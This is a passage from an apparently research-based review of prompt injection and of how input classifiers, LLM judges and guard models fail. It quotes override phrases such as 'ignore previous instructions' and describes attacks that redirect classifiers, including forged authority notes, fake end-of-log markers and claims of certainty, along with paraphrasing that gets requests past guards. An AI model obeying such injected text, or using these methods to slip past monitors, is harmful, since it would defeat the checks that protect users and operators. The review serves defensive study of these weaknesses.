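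On September 11, Riley Goodside posted a simpler demonstration. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the directions and output a joke instead. GPT-3 output the joke, and did so again after he added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain a trick. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) discussed these examples the next day and popularized the name "prompt injection".

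In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, such as grammar correction, and inserted text instructing the model to ignore its task and print a fixed string. This attack, which they called goal hijacking, succeeded 58.6% of the time on text-davinci-002, the newest of the five GPT-3 models they tested, and between 13.8% and 30.5% of the time on the other four. One plausible reason is that a model better at following the developer's instructions is also better at following an attacker's.

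The stock "ignore" phrase was neither necessary nor sufficient, even on text-davinci-002, the model where it became famous. In *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, Selvi (2022) tried six versions of Goodside's sentence on that model, and four worked. Two of those didn't contain the word "ignore", while one of the two failures began with "Ignore above". Six trials are few, and Selvi notes that the same text can fail once and then work on a retry.

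### Why a model may follow instructions in its data

An application built on a language model usually has a template. The developer writes an instruction such as "Translate the following text into French", the program pastes the user's text underneath, and the model receives both as one string. Selvi explains that the model therefore has no reliable way to tell instructions from data.

Databases have a similar flaw called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their current architecture. One OpenAI model already had separate fields for the instruction and the input, but it still followed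 instructions in the input.

Today's chat models take a system message from the developer and a message from the user. The software joins these into a single sequence with markers between them. The model is trained to give the system message more weight, but because this behavior is learned, it can fail.

An LLM judge has the same weakness. Its prompt might consist of a question about whether a document contains a harmful request, the document itself, and the words "Answer Yes or No." The judge computes the probability of each answer from the whole prompt, so a sentence in the document such as "The right answer is No" can influence the result. Only the judge's training can reduce that influence.

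Redirection can also distort the score without making the judge answer No. Suppose a web page tells its reader to drop the current task and recommend a kettle. A judge that starts to comply might give 95% probability to "This" as its first word, 0.2% to Yes and 0.4% to No. The usual formula then gives

risk = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.004) = 0.33

With a threshold of 0.5, the page passes. The score looks ordinary, but the two probabilities behind it add up to less than 1%. An operator can detect this by recording their sum as well as their ratio.

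### Instructions to the model and instructions to the classifier

In a system with an input classifier, at least two programs process the input, starting with the classifier. "Ignore previous instructions" doesn't specify which program it is meant for.

A classifier has to recognize instructions aimed at the protected model, such as text on a web page telling a shopping assistant to drop its rules and recommend a kettle. It also has to avoid obeying instructions aimed at itself, such as text on the same page telling any filter to mark the page as safe. A classifier can have one of these abilities without the other.

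One text can contain instructions for both the model and the classifier. Willison quotes a 2022 example by Marco Buono, in which a passage for translation contained instructions for the translator to output a joke and for the "injection detector" to report that no injection had taken place. GPT-3, acting as the detector, reported that none had.

| Classifier | Instruction for the protected model | Instruction for the classifier |
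|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | Blocks it if the wording is on the list | Can't obey; extra words may add matches |
| Encoder trained to find injections | Often reacts to stock wording | Can't obey, but the score may change |
| Guard model for harmful content | Should pass it if the content is harmless | May obey, depending on its training |
| LLM judge | Depends on what its prompt asks | May obey |
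| Probe | Depends on its training examples | Has no instructions to drop, but the protected model's activations may change |

A keyword filter can't follow instructions, but added text can still change its output. Under Akinrele and Gowda's rules, for example, a sentence about homework can lower the score of a borderline prompt because it changes which words the filter counts.

A guard model such as Llama Guard looks for harmful content, so detecting an instruction to recommend a kettle is outside its task. Adding "ignore previous instructions" to a harmful request doesn't hide the request, since the guard model still receives all of it. The phrase helps the attacker only if the guard model follows it or if the added words lower the harm score. A classifier that reads the whole exchange can also use the protected model's answer.

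Fine-tuning can make a classifier much less likely to follow instructions injected into its input. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) tested a GPT-3 classifier on 29 labeling rules. When the text contained injected instructions, the classifier reached 90% accuracy on only two rules. After a further round of fine-tuning on 500 examples, it did so on 27. The same fine-tuning helped far less with changes in formatting and spacing, where the classifier reached 90% on only 8 and 11 rules, respectively.

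Fine-tuned guard models may still be vulnerable to redirection. McCauley and Schulz, at the security company HiddenLayer, later found that injected text can push a guardrail model's reported confidence below the level at which it flags an input (cited in Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*).

Selvi describes a detector that checks whether a user's text stops a model from following instructions. The developer gives the model the text along with an instruction to repeat a random code. If the model returns the code, the text probably hasn't redirected it, and the program passes the text to the real application. Otherwise, the program rejects the text. An attacker may get past the detector with a text that has no effect during the check but works afterwards.

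### Telling a classifier that the text is safe

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas directly tested instructions aimed at the classifier. Besides the encoders from the previous section, the study includes an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to answer whether the input contains a prompt injection. Biswas computed the judge's score from the probabilities of Yes and No and set its threshold the same way as for the encoders. Under normal conditions the judge was the best of the four detectors, missing 31% of direct injections while the three encoders missed between 53% and 84%.

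Biswas then appended a short instruction to each of about 210 malicious inputs. The instruction claimed that someone had verified the content as safe and told the classifier to answer No.

| | LLM judge | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, original | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.176 |
| Mean score, instruction added | 0.017 | 0.353 | 0.666 |
| Miss rate, original | 0.708 | 0.557 | 0.681 |
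| Miss rate, instruction added | 0.809 | 0.043 | 0.186 |
| Attacks newly missed | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks newly caught | 10 | 108 | 104 |

The judge's miss rate rose by only ten percentage points, but it had little room to rise because the judge was already missing most of these attacks. The published rates are consistent with the judge catching 61 of 209 attacks without the added instruction and 40 with it. The judge newly missed 31 attacks, so the instruction worked on about half of those it had been catching. It also caught ten attacks it had previously missed, perhaps because it correctly recognized the added sentence as an injection. A split as uneven as 31 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times.

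This result comes from one small open model and one wording of the instruction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other judges. An effect in this direction is expected from a model that follows instructions.

The encoders caught far more attacks when the text included an instruction meant to make it pass as safe. Prompt Guard 2 went from catching 93 of 210 attacks to catching 201, and Protect AI's model went from 67 to 171. This happened because encoders can't follow the instruction, but its vocabulary resembles the attacks in their training data.

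This is not robustness, because the attacker chooses whether to add the instruction. An attacker facing an encoder can leave it out, and the miss rate returns to 56% or 68%. Also rewording the injection as ordinary prose raises the miss rate further, as the previous section described.

Their sensitivity to this vocabulary can also lead them to flag harmless prompts. Someone following a recipe might reasonably ask, "Should I ignore the previous instruction about kneading if the dough is sticky?" Biswas ran all the detectors on NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections. Protect AI's model flagged 46% of them, and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19% and 13%. The judge, which an attacker could persuade not to flag an attack, had the lowest rate at 2.9%.

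Part of the encoders' improvement also depends on their very low thresholds. Prompt Guard 2's threshold was 0.004, so a small rise in score was enough to catch an attack. With the instruction added, its mean score was 0.353. If scores can't be negative, at most 71% of them can have been 0.5 or higher. At a threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 would therefore have missed at least 29% of these inputs instead of 4%.

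*ICL-Evader* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that false claims of safety can also mislead language models that classify from a few labeled examples in their prompt.

### Forged authority in security logs

An attacker doesn't have to tell a classifier to ignore anything. It may be enough to pretend to be someone whose opinion counts.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, studied this in security logs, the records a company's servers keep of who connected and what they sent. Security teams now use language models to sort these logs. Some of the fields contain text that an intruder wrote, such as a web address or an attempted username, so an intruder can put a message to the model in the record of the intrusion.

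The study has 48 conditions, combining four kinds of injected text, four defenses and three tasks. Each condition used 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious. The researchers added the injected text to one field of each malicious entry and gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the classification task, an attack succeeded if the model labeled a malicious entry benign.

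The four kinds of text were a literal override such as "ignore previous instructions", a note supposedly from the security team, a forged end to the log followed by a false verdict, and an override formatted to look like encoded data. The undefended prompt included the fields as plain text. The structured prompt put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two defenses built on the structured prompt. Sanitizing replaced suspicious keywords, and constraining forced the output into a fixed set of labels.

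| Share of malicious entries labeled benign | Undefended | Structured | Sanitized | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Forged end of log | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Imitation of encoded text | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The literal override failed on all 120 entries under every defense. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that developers have trained models against this well-known phrase. The override may also have failed because it is itself suspicious in a security log. A model checking for signs of attack would likely label such an entry malicious even without training to resist the phrase. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the researchers left the benign entries unchanged.

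Forged authority suppressed 82 of 120 detections (68%) against the undefended prompt. The structured prompt, which added a few tags and a sentence of explanation, reduced this to 15%. But forging the end of the log worked equally well against both prompts, so tags don't solve the general problem.

Oddly, forged authority succeeded more often with constrained output than with the structured prompt alone. The difference between 33% and 15% is too large to be chance, though the difference between 22% and 15% could easily be noise. Pandey and Bhujang propose that a forced choice between two labels tips doubtful cases towards "benign", but the paper's example of constrained output has three labels, including "suspicious", and the cause remains unclear.

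In the other two tasks, literal overrides succeeded in up to 15% of cases when the model wrote a summary and up to 9% when it recommended a response. Summaries were also far more vulnerable to the forged end of the log, which succeeded 96% of the time without a defense. The model seldom wrote the word "benign" in these summaries, but it left out the attack or made it sound minor, which an operator who checks only the final label would miss.

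The researchers also built a simulator from earlier findings on prompt injection. It predicted that literal overrides would suppress 92% of detections against the undefended prompt, but they actually suppressed none. This is a good reason not to use success rates from 2022 to predict how well the phrase will work now.

### Tests on newer models

gpt-4o-mini dates from 2024, and it would be natural to hope that newer models also resist forged authority. Yao and colleagues tested three that were current in November 2026: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Moonshot's Kimi-K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash. They also tested Microsoft-Decision-1 and Jev 1.14, two "decision models" whose providers offer them only for choosing among given options.

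The main task was to sort news articles into four topics. The researchers appended a fake system message to each article, presenting a wrong topic as verified by editors. They didn't include an instruction to ignore anything. In a second version, they added that the label was certain and asked for full probability. The table shows how often each system gave the attacker's label in the larger of two test runs, with about 385 articles per system.

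| | Note alone | With a claim of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 65% | 100% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 30% | 100% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 1% | 75% |
| Jev 1.14 | 10% | 16% |

Adding one sentence made the three general models get every article counted wrong. A short warning that the article was untrusted and that the model should never follow instructions in it lowered the plain note's success rate by 13 to 22 percentage points. The warning had almost no effect on the stronger version, which still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

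These figures probably overstate the danger to safety classifiers. An editor's note about an article's topic could be genuine, so it is reasonable for a model to file the article accordingly. A note in a suspicious document saying that the document is safe doesn't deserve that trust, and a model may well treat it differently. Yao and colleagues tested only topic classification and the sentiment of film reviews, so there is no direct measurement of how these models would behave as safety judges.

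The decision models are the closest in the study to a guard model. Microsoft-Decision-1 is an open language model that Microsoft trained further for this kind of task. The plain note hardly ever affected it, and the stronger note failed on all 384 articles when the short warning was present. But the researchers also searched, without the warning, through combinations of prewritten parts for the text that worked best on each system. The best text succeeded on 95% of articles for Microsoft-Decision-1 and 78% for Jev. Resistance to one or two known notes is therefore weak evidence of resistance to redirection in general.

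A classifier's score isn't a reliable sign of redirection, either. Yao and colleagues used an alarm that flagged unusually low model confidence, with a target of 5% false alarms on normal articles. For the three general models, the alarm missed 36% to 54% of the wrong answers caused by the plain note and 95% to 100% of those caused by the stronger one.

The study also gives some idea of how far the separation between system and user messages can be trusted. The researchers put markers around each article and added rules to treat everything between them as data. When the rules came after the question, the stronger note still succeeded on 33% of articles with gpt-6-luna. When identical rules were in the system message instead, it succeeded on 3%. A forged end marker, which made the note appear to be outside the article, succeeded 89% of the time in the first arrangement and 4% in the second.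 The model has clearly learned to give the system message priority, but some attacks still get through.

### Does the phrase lower classifier accuracy?

Adding "ignore previous instructions" to a prompt lowered GPT-3's accuracy when Branch and colleagues used it to assign labels. That result does not hold for input classifiers in general, although people often state it as if it did.

Override-like wording tends to raise the score from an encoder trained to find injections. The encoder then catches more attacks that contain such wording, and any loss of accuracy comes from false alarms on harmless texts, such as the question about kneading. For an LLM judge, the effect depends largely on whether the text addresses the judge or the protected model. A judge looking for injections can detect a command to the protected model, but a command to the judge itself may change its answer. Even when the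 text addresses the judge, the literal phrase "ignore previous instructions" may have no effect while a forged note from an administrator succeeds, as happened with gpt-4o-mini.

A test that uses only stock wording can make a weak classifier look strong. gpt-4o-mini labeled none of the 120 malicious log entries benign when they contained a literal override, but with an undefended prompt it labeled 68% of similar entries benign when they used forged authority. Prompt Guard 2 caught 201 of 210 attacks that told it to answer No, but missed nearly every injection that a language model had reworded.

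## Why classifiers react to wording more than to intent

In Biswas's tests, rewording an injection lowered a detector's score and adding stock attack vocabulary raised it. A common explanation covers both results:

1. Training adjusts a classifier until its scores match the labels, and anything in the text that predicts the label will do.
2. In the training data, certain words and turns of phrase predict the label well.
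3. The score therefore follows those words and phrases (surface cues), whether or not they are what makes a text harmful.
4. A paraphrase can replace the surface cues and keep the intent, so the score drops although the request is the same.

Few people would dispute that training works this way. How far the rest of the argument holds has to be tested, and it varies a lot between classifiers.

### A film-spoiler filter

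Suppose a film forum wants to block requests for spoilers, and its filter looks for two words:

score = sigmoid(−3 + 2.5 × [contains "ending"] + 2.5 × [contains "killer"])

Each bracket is 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A weight of 2.5 multiplies the odds of "spoiler" by e^2.5, or about 12. Training would produce roughly that weight if the odds of finding the word were 12 times as high in spoiler requests as in other messages and the two words occurred independently within each group.

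| Message | Asks for a spoiler? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me the ending: who is the killer?" | Yes | 0.88 |
| "Who turns out to have done it in the last scene?" | Yes | 0.05 |
| "Can I buy the killer whale film's ending music?" | No | 0.88 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter passes a request for a spoiler and blocks a question about music. Both errors happen because the score depends only on the two words. Better weights wouldn't help, because the question about the killer and the question about the whale film contain the same two words and so get the same score with any weights.

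Real classifiers have millions of weights and process words in context, so they could do much better than this. Whether they do depends partly on whether the training data include examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

### Which words predict the label

The cues in real training data are often not the ones you would guess. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, examined the training data of WildGuard, a guard model whose makers published their dataset. They gave each word w a score for each label y, called local mutual information:

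LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, and the fraction is how much more likely the label becomes when the word is present. A word scores high if it is common and makes the label more likely.

The five strongest cues for "safe" were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Cues for "harmful" included "Write", "Generate" and "Create". None of these cues has much to do with harm. Much of the data is synthetic, and the harmless prompts tended to be questions and the harmful ones orders. By these cues alone, "How do I bake a loaf of bread?" looks safer than "Write me a bread recipe."

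To test whether guard models use such cues, the researchers strung together random words from the "harmful" list. A guard should pass these strings because they are meaningless, but WildGuard and another guard model, NemoGuard, generally rejected more of them as the strings got longer. The researchers also added words from the "safe" list to 683 harmful prompts. NemoGuard then passed 135 of the prompts and WildGuard passed 20, while their ordinary catch rates on that dataset imply about 40 and 5 without the extra words. The cues therefore affected the results, but NemoGuard still caught 80% of the prompts.

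The same paper contains evidence that WildGuard does more than count words. In its training data, about 10% of the words in harmful prompts come from the "safe" list and 34% from the "harmful" list. In the harmful prompts of XSTest, a public test set, 36% of the words come from the "safe" list and 14% from the "harmful" list. A classifier that only counted words would miss most of these prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

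The cues also carry some useful information. Tasawong and colleagues tried to remove their influence by scoring each prompt a second time with its words shuffled, then subtracting a share of that score from the original. At full strength, discounting the "harmful" words raised WildGuard's average precision over six test sets from 69% to 75%. But its catch rate fell from 94% to 86%, apparently because it had been catching some attacks by their vocabulary.

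### The same request in softer words

A direct test of the argument has to change the wording and keep the intent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and prepared each at three levels of explicitness. For a harmless request, the levels might be:

- indirect: "How might one go about turning flour into a loaf?"
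- direct: "How do I bake bread?"
- blunt: "Give me instructions for baking bread."

Two LLM judges checked that the versions had the same intent, and two people confirmed this on a sample, though they found it harder to tell the direct versions from the blunt ones. Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts.

| Guard model | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | AUC on indirect |
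|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 |

All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. Wording had the least effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is by far the largest and reasons about a written policy before it answers. But it missed about a quarter of the blunt requests, more than the other guards did.

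Softening a request seems to get it past the guard and also make the protected model more willing to answer. Karne tested whether the softened requests were just milder ones, which a guard may be right to pass, by looking at how a protected model, Google's Gemma-4-31B, responded. It answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once in eight tries, and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two independent graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it against the original request, so most of these softened requests still obtained what the original asked for. In Biswas's rewording test, by contrast, the reworded injections also worked less often.

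Karne also changed Qwen3Guard's activations directly, leaving the text unchanged. Using half of the requests, he computed the average difference between the activations for the blunt and indirect versions. He then added that difference to the activations for indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of these before the change, 57% after he added a fifth of the difference, and 100% after he added all of it. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. A difference computed entirely from harmless requests, rewritten at the same three levels, raised the rate to 96%.

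That last result is the most informative, because the added signal contained bluntness but no harmful subject matter. But it comes from one guard, and adding a large vector to a model's activations can produce states that no real text would produce. Karne describes the result as consistent with the other findings, not as proof of them.

### Injections with harmless wording

Karne's guards screen for harmful content, but a prompt injection detector should also flag a harmless instruction where it doesn't belong. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas tested whether the study's three encoders flag such instructions.

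The experiment varied an instruction's wording and its placement. The instruction either had harmful wording or made a harmless-sounding demand that changes the assistant's behaviour, such as answering in emoji. It appeared either alone or inside a document. A detector that recognises misplaced instructions should score the version inside a document higher, because that placement makes the instruction an indirect injection.

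| Mean score | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

The harmlessly worded instruction inside a document is an injection, and its mean scores were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. Putting an instruction into a document lowered the score in every case but one, where it rose from 0.001 to 0.005.

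Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content and not to the structure of an injection. The claim about structure is well supported. The claim about harmful content fits the larger Prompt Guard 2, which scored harmful wording far higher in both positions, but it doesn't fit Protect AI's model, which scored a harmless instruction on its own more than twice as high as a harmful one. Protect AI's model may be reacting to the look of a short, bare command, which would also be a surface cue.

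Documents are longer than single instructions, but length doesn't cause the drop. Biswas tested this by surrounding the same harmlessly worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, Protect AI's model scored them 0.007 on average in coherent text and 0.600 in padding of the same length. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model scored them near zero throughout.

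Protect AI's model flagged 39.7% of the harmless emails and tables in the main test. Its score seems to depend heavily on the surrounding text, which may raise or lower it, and only a little on whether someone has added an instruction.

The main test included 150 injections that change the assistant's behaviour and 60 that insert harmful content.

| Miss rate | Behaviour-changing | Harmful content |
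|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Again, only the larger Prompt Guard 2 shows a big difference between the two kinds of injection. It missed 3 of the 30 that inserted misinformation and 25 of the 30 that demanded a translation.

Prompt Guard 2 was arguably not designed to catch some of the attacks it missed. Meta describes it as a detector of "explicit, known attack patterns" and reports that its training makes it score prompts similar to known attacks highest. A demand for a translation that never mentions earlier instructions isn't an explicit override.

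The experiment has other limits. The detectors are small, and all the documents come from one benchmark, with the injection always at the end. According to the paper, the median input was 19 tokens long, about the length of a sentence, so the results may not carry over to long web pages. Biswas also labels the wording experiment exploratory because he designed it after seeing the main results.

### Harmless text with attack words

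If scores follow surface cues, harmless text that contains those cues should cause false alarms. To measure this, Li and Liu (2024) built the NotInject test set in *InjecGuard*, which Biswas later used. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in injections than in ordinary prompts. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks. The same model then wrote harmless sentences around the remaining words, and the researchers checked them by hand. The prompts are split equally between those with one, two and three trigger words.

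In 2024 the results were dreadful. The first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of these harmless prompts and Protect AI's v2 model flagged 43%. On a question about whether it is all right to ignore a warning in some code, Protect AI's model put most of its attention on the word "ignore". (Attention shows which words a model draws on as it processes a text, but it is weak evidence of what decided the result.)

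By the time of Biswas's test, the false-alarm rate for the larger Prompt Guard had dropped from 99% to 19% with its second version, a large improvement, particularly since Biswas's low thresholds make false alarms more likely. Protect AI's model still had a false-alarm rate of 46%, and at the same threshold it missed 69% of the behaviour-changing injections. It makes both kinds of error, as the spoiler filter does when it blocks the whale film and misses the reworded question.

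Recent guard models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false alarms for ShieldGemma and at most 3.5% for Qwen3Guard and for Llama Guard 3 and 4. A Granite model did worst, with a rate that rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, as one would expect from a score that adds up cues. But these guards mostly look for harmful content, and words like "ignore" are not strong cues for it, so a low rate on NotInject may only mean that a guard has different cues. In Li and Liu's tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged only one of the 339 harmless prompts but missed 72% of the injections.

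For harmful content, the equivalent test uses alarming words in innocent questions, such as how to kill a Python process. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of such questions. They also reversed the usual paraphrase test by having a language model replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the grammar, producing sentences like "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences, but 0% to 17% after they were reworded with the same meaning. The phrasing changed the label while the meaning stayed harmless, although some of the alarms may be due to the oddness of sentences like the bread example.

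Wang and colleagues also found that a simple word-count classifier did nearly as well as the probes on the original test sets, with accuracy between 84% and 100%. Counting words is therefore enough to do well on these test sets, but this doesn't show that the probes count words, so the reworded sentences are better evidence. *The Illusion of Intent* removed the words that signal an attack and reports that the AUC of its probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far worse than guessing and means that, in about 90% or more of comparisons between an altered attack and a harmless prompt, the probes ranked the attack as safer.

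Whether an alarm is a mistake sometimes depends on what the classifier is meant to detect. *GLiGuard* (2026) lists prompts that begin with "ignore all previous instructions" and then ask for something innocent among its false positives. A classifier for harmful content should allow such a prompt, but Prompt Guard 2 should flag it under Meta's definition.

### Changing only the training data

The experiments so far show that classifiers' scores depend on wording, but not that the training data cause this. Testing that would require training the same classifier on different data.

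*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes that monitor an AI agent's activations as it reads emails and files. In the standard training data, the attack examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. The two groups therefore differ in position and length as well as in content. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

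The researchers then added harmless examples that match the attacks, either the same moment in a conversation without an injection or a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They used six open models and tested on new tasks in the same simulated applications.

| Median share of harmless cases flagged | Standard training data | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 59% | 17% |
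| Harmless notice in attack formatting | 95% | 11% |

The classifier was the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the data. The probe with standard data usually scored attacks higher than the same moments without an injection (AUC 0.92), but at the default threshold it flagged most of both.

Karne got similar results with wording when he fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on different mixtures of examples. After training on a mixture where indirect wording occurred mainly in harmful examples, the guard flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, up from 0.6% before fine-tuning. The rate was 1.1% when the harmless examples came in the same three levels of explicitness as the harmful ones. Karne also made indirect wording a sign of safety for the guard. He added 1,350 harmless, indirectly worded prompts that touch on harmful subjects to a mixture without softened harmful requests,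 and the guard's catch rate on the indirect requests that Gemma answers fell from 42% to under 4%.

A few examples can strengthen a cue. Li and Liu added 435 injections, in formats such as emails and spreadsheets, to a training set of more than 76,000 texts. Their detector's catch rate rose from 70% to 76% of attacks, but its false-alarm rate on NotInject rose from 25% to 36%. Some of this could be ordinary variation between training runs.

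A cue loses its predictive value if it appears equally often under both labels. The training data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) apply this principle with 155,769 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. Each keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but replaces the harmful purpose with a legitimate one, such as history or journalism. For the spoiler filter, this would mean adding many innocent messages about endings and killers. The two words would then predict very little, and the filter would have to learn other cues.

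### Poor ranking and misplaced thresholds

A classifier can miss an attack because its scores don't separate attacks from harmless text, or because the scores do separate them but the threshold is in the wrong place. Akinrele and Gowda make this distinction between the quality of a detector's ranking and the quality of its decisions.

The spoiler filter has a ranking problem. It scores both "Who turns out to have done it in the last scene?" and "What time does the film start?" at 0.05, so no threshold can block the first and pass the second. If the second question had scored 0.01, a threshold of 0.03 would have separated them.

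Biswas's results for behaviour-changing injections include both kinds of failure. The original thresholds came from ordinary prompts, but for the encoders, Biswas also reset the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents.

| | AUC | Harmless documents flagged | Injections missed | Injections missed after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.42 | 39.7% | 69% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.63 | 14.5% | 69% | 96% |
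| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.59 | 2.7% | 97% | 100% |
| LLM judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.91 | 0.1% | 80.5% | not reported |

The encoders don't reliably rank injected documents above harmless ones. Protect AI's AUC was 0.42, so a random harmless document outscored a random injected one more often than not. Resetting the thresholds raised the miss rates, because the original thresholds had caught as many injections as they did only by flagging far too many harmless documents.

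The LLM judge missed more of these injections than the two larger encoders, but it generally scored them higher than harmless documents. At the original threshold it flagged only one harmless document in a thousand, so an operator could lower the threshold and catch more injections. Biswas calls this purely a threshold problem, which is probably too strong without a miss rate at a lower threshold. A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at 1% false alarms, as the earlier Prompt Guard figures showed.

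A high AUC alone doesn't show that moving the threshold will be enough to catch indirect requests. In Karne's test, Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.85 on these requests but flagged only 40% of them. Karne had set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, using the same prompts as for the AUC. An operator would want the threshold there, but too many indirect requests scored below it. Allowing 10% false alarms helped, but the four guards on average still passed more than a third of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in their softer form.

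Biswas argues that missed attacks don't get borderline scores, so operators can't rely on a slower check of borderline inputs to catch them. His measure, severity, is the average of one minus the score over all missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and every type of attack he could measure, which would mean that the detectors score missed attacks as almost certainly harmless.

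Much of this follows from the low threshold. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, and a missed attack must score below that, so its severity had to be above 0.996. The measured severity for behaviour-changing injections was 0.998, which means the average missed attack scored about 0.002. Scores spread evenly between zero and the threshold would give the same average. The evidence is better for Protect AI's model, where missed injections averaged 0.007, a quarter of its 0.028 threshold.

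A slower check could review every document that scores just below such a low threshold, but it would have to read a large share of the traffic. The encoders have AUCs of 0.42 to 0.63, so many harmless documents score as high as the injections.

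## Why benchmark accuracy falls on unfamiliar prompts

A classifier that reacts to wording can still score well on a test if the prompts resemble its training data. Many published accuracy figures come from such tests. When researchers test the same classifiers on prompts from other sources, accuracy usually drops, in one case by 57 percentage points.

These drops have causes besides wording. Unfamiliar prompts also differ from the training data in topic and format, and some are harder. Because a test on unfamiliar prompts changes several of these things at once, an operator can use it to judge how far to trust a published figure, but not how much of the drop comes from wording. A paraphrase test, such as Biswas's, isolates wording by keeping the request and changing only the words.

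### How a random split leaks wording

Researchers often shuffle a collection of labelled prompts, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the collection into five parts, then train and test five times, using a different part as the test set each time. The collection may include a hundred prompts written from one template, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Test prompts can therefore closely resemble training prompts, even though no prompt appears in both sets.

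Take a collection that contains "How long should I bake a rye loaf?" and "How long should I bake a wheat loaf?" If one of them lands in the test set, the classifier has probably trained on the other and can copy its label. Let p be the share of prompts used for training and k the number of near-duplicates that a test prompt has. The chance that at least one of them is in the training data is about

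1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With five folds, p is 0.8, so the chance is 80% for a prompt with one near-duplicate and 99% for a prompt with three.

Near-duplicates are common in the standard attack sets. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity between every pair of prompts in AdvBench and in HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests widely used in safety papers. AdvBench has only 520 prompts, and over 45% of them are nearly identical to another prompt in the set at a similarity threshold of 0.95. More than 11% are almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench has far less duplication, with 16% duplicated at that threshold, though its mathematics sample had only 3.5%.

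Prompts that aren't duplicates can still share stock phrases. Golchin and Wetter found that both sets overuse alarming expressions such as "without getting caught", which appear in requests on different subjects. A classifier that learns such a phrase from one half of AdvBench can use it to recognise prompts in the other half. Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely incriminate themselves like this. Their claim is plausible, but it is a judgement, because they compared the sets with mathematics problems and not with a sample of real attacks.

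### Holding out a whole dataset

One remedy is to split the data by source. The researcher holds out one dataset, trains on the others, tests on the held-out one, and repeats this for each dataset. This keeps prompts from the same template on the same side of the split.

Fomin used linear probes on the activations of four language models to classify 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The datasets include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, and harmless material such as office email.

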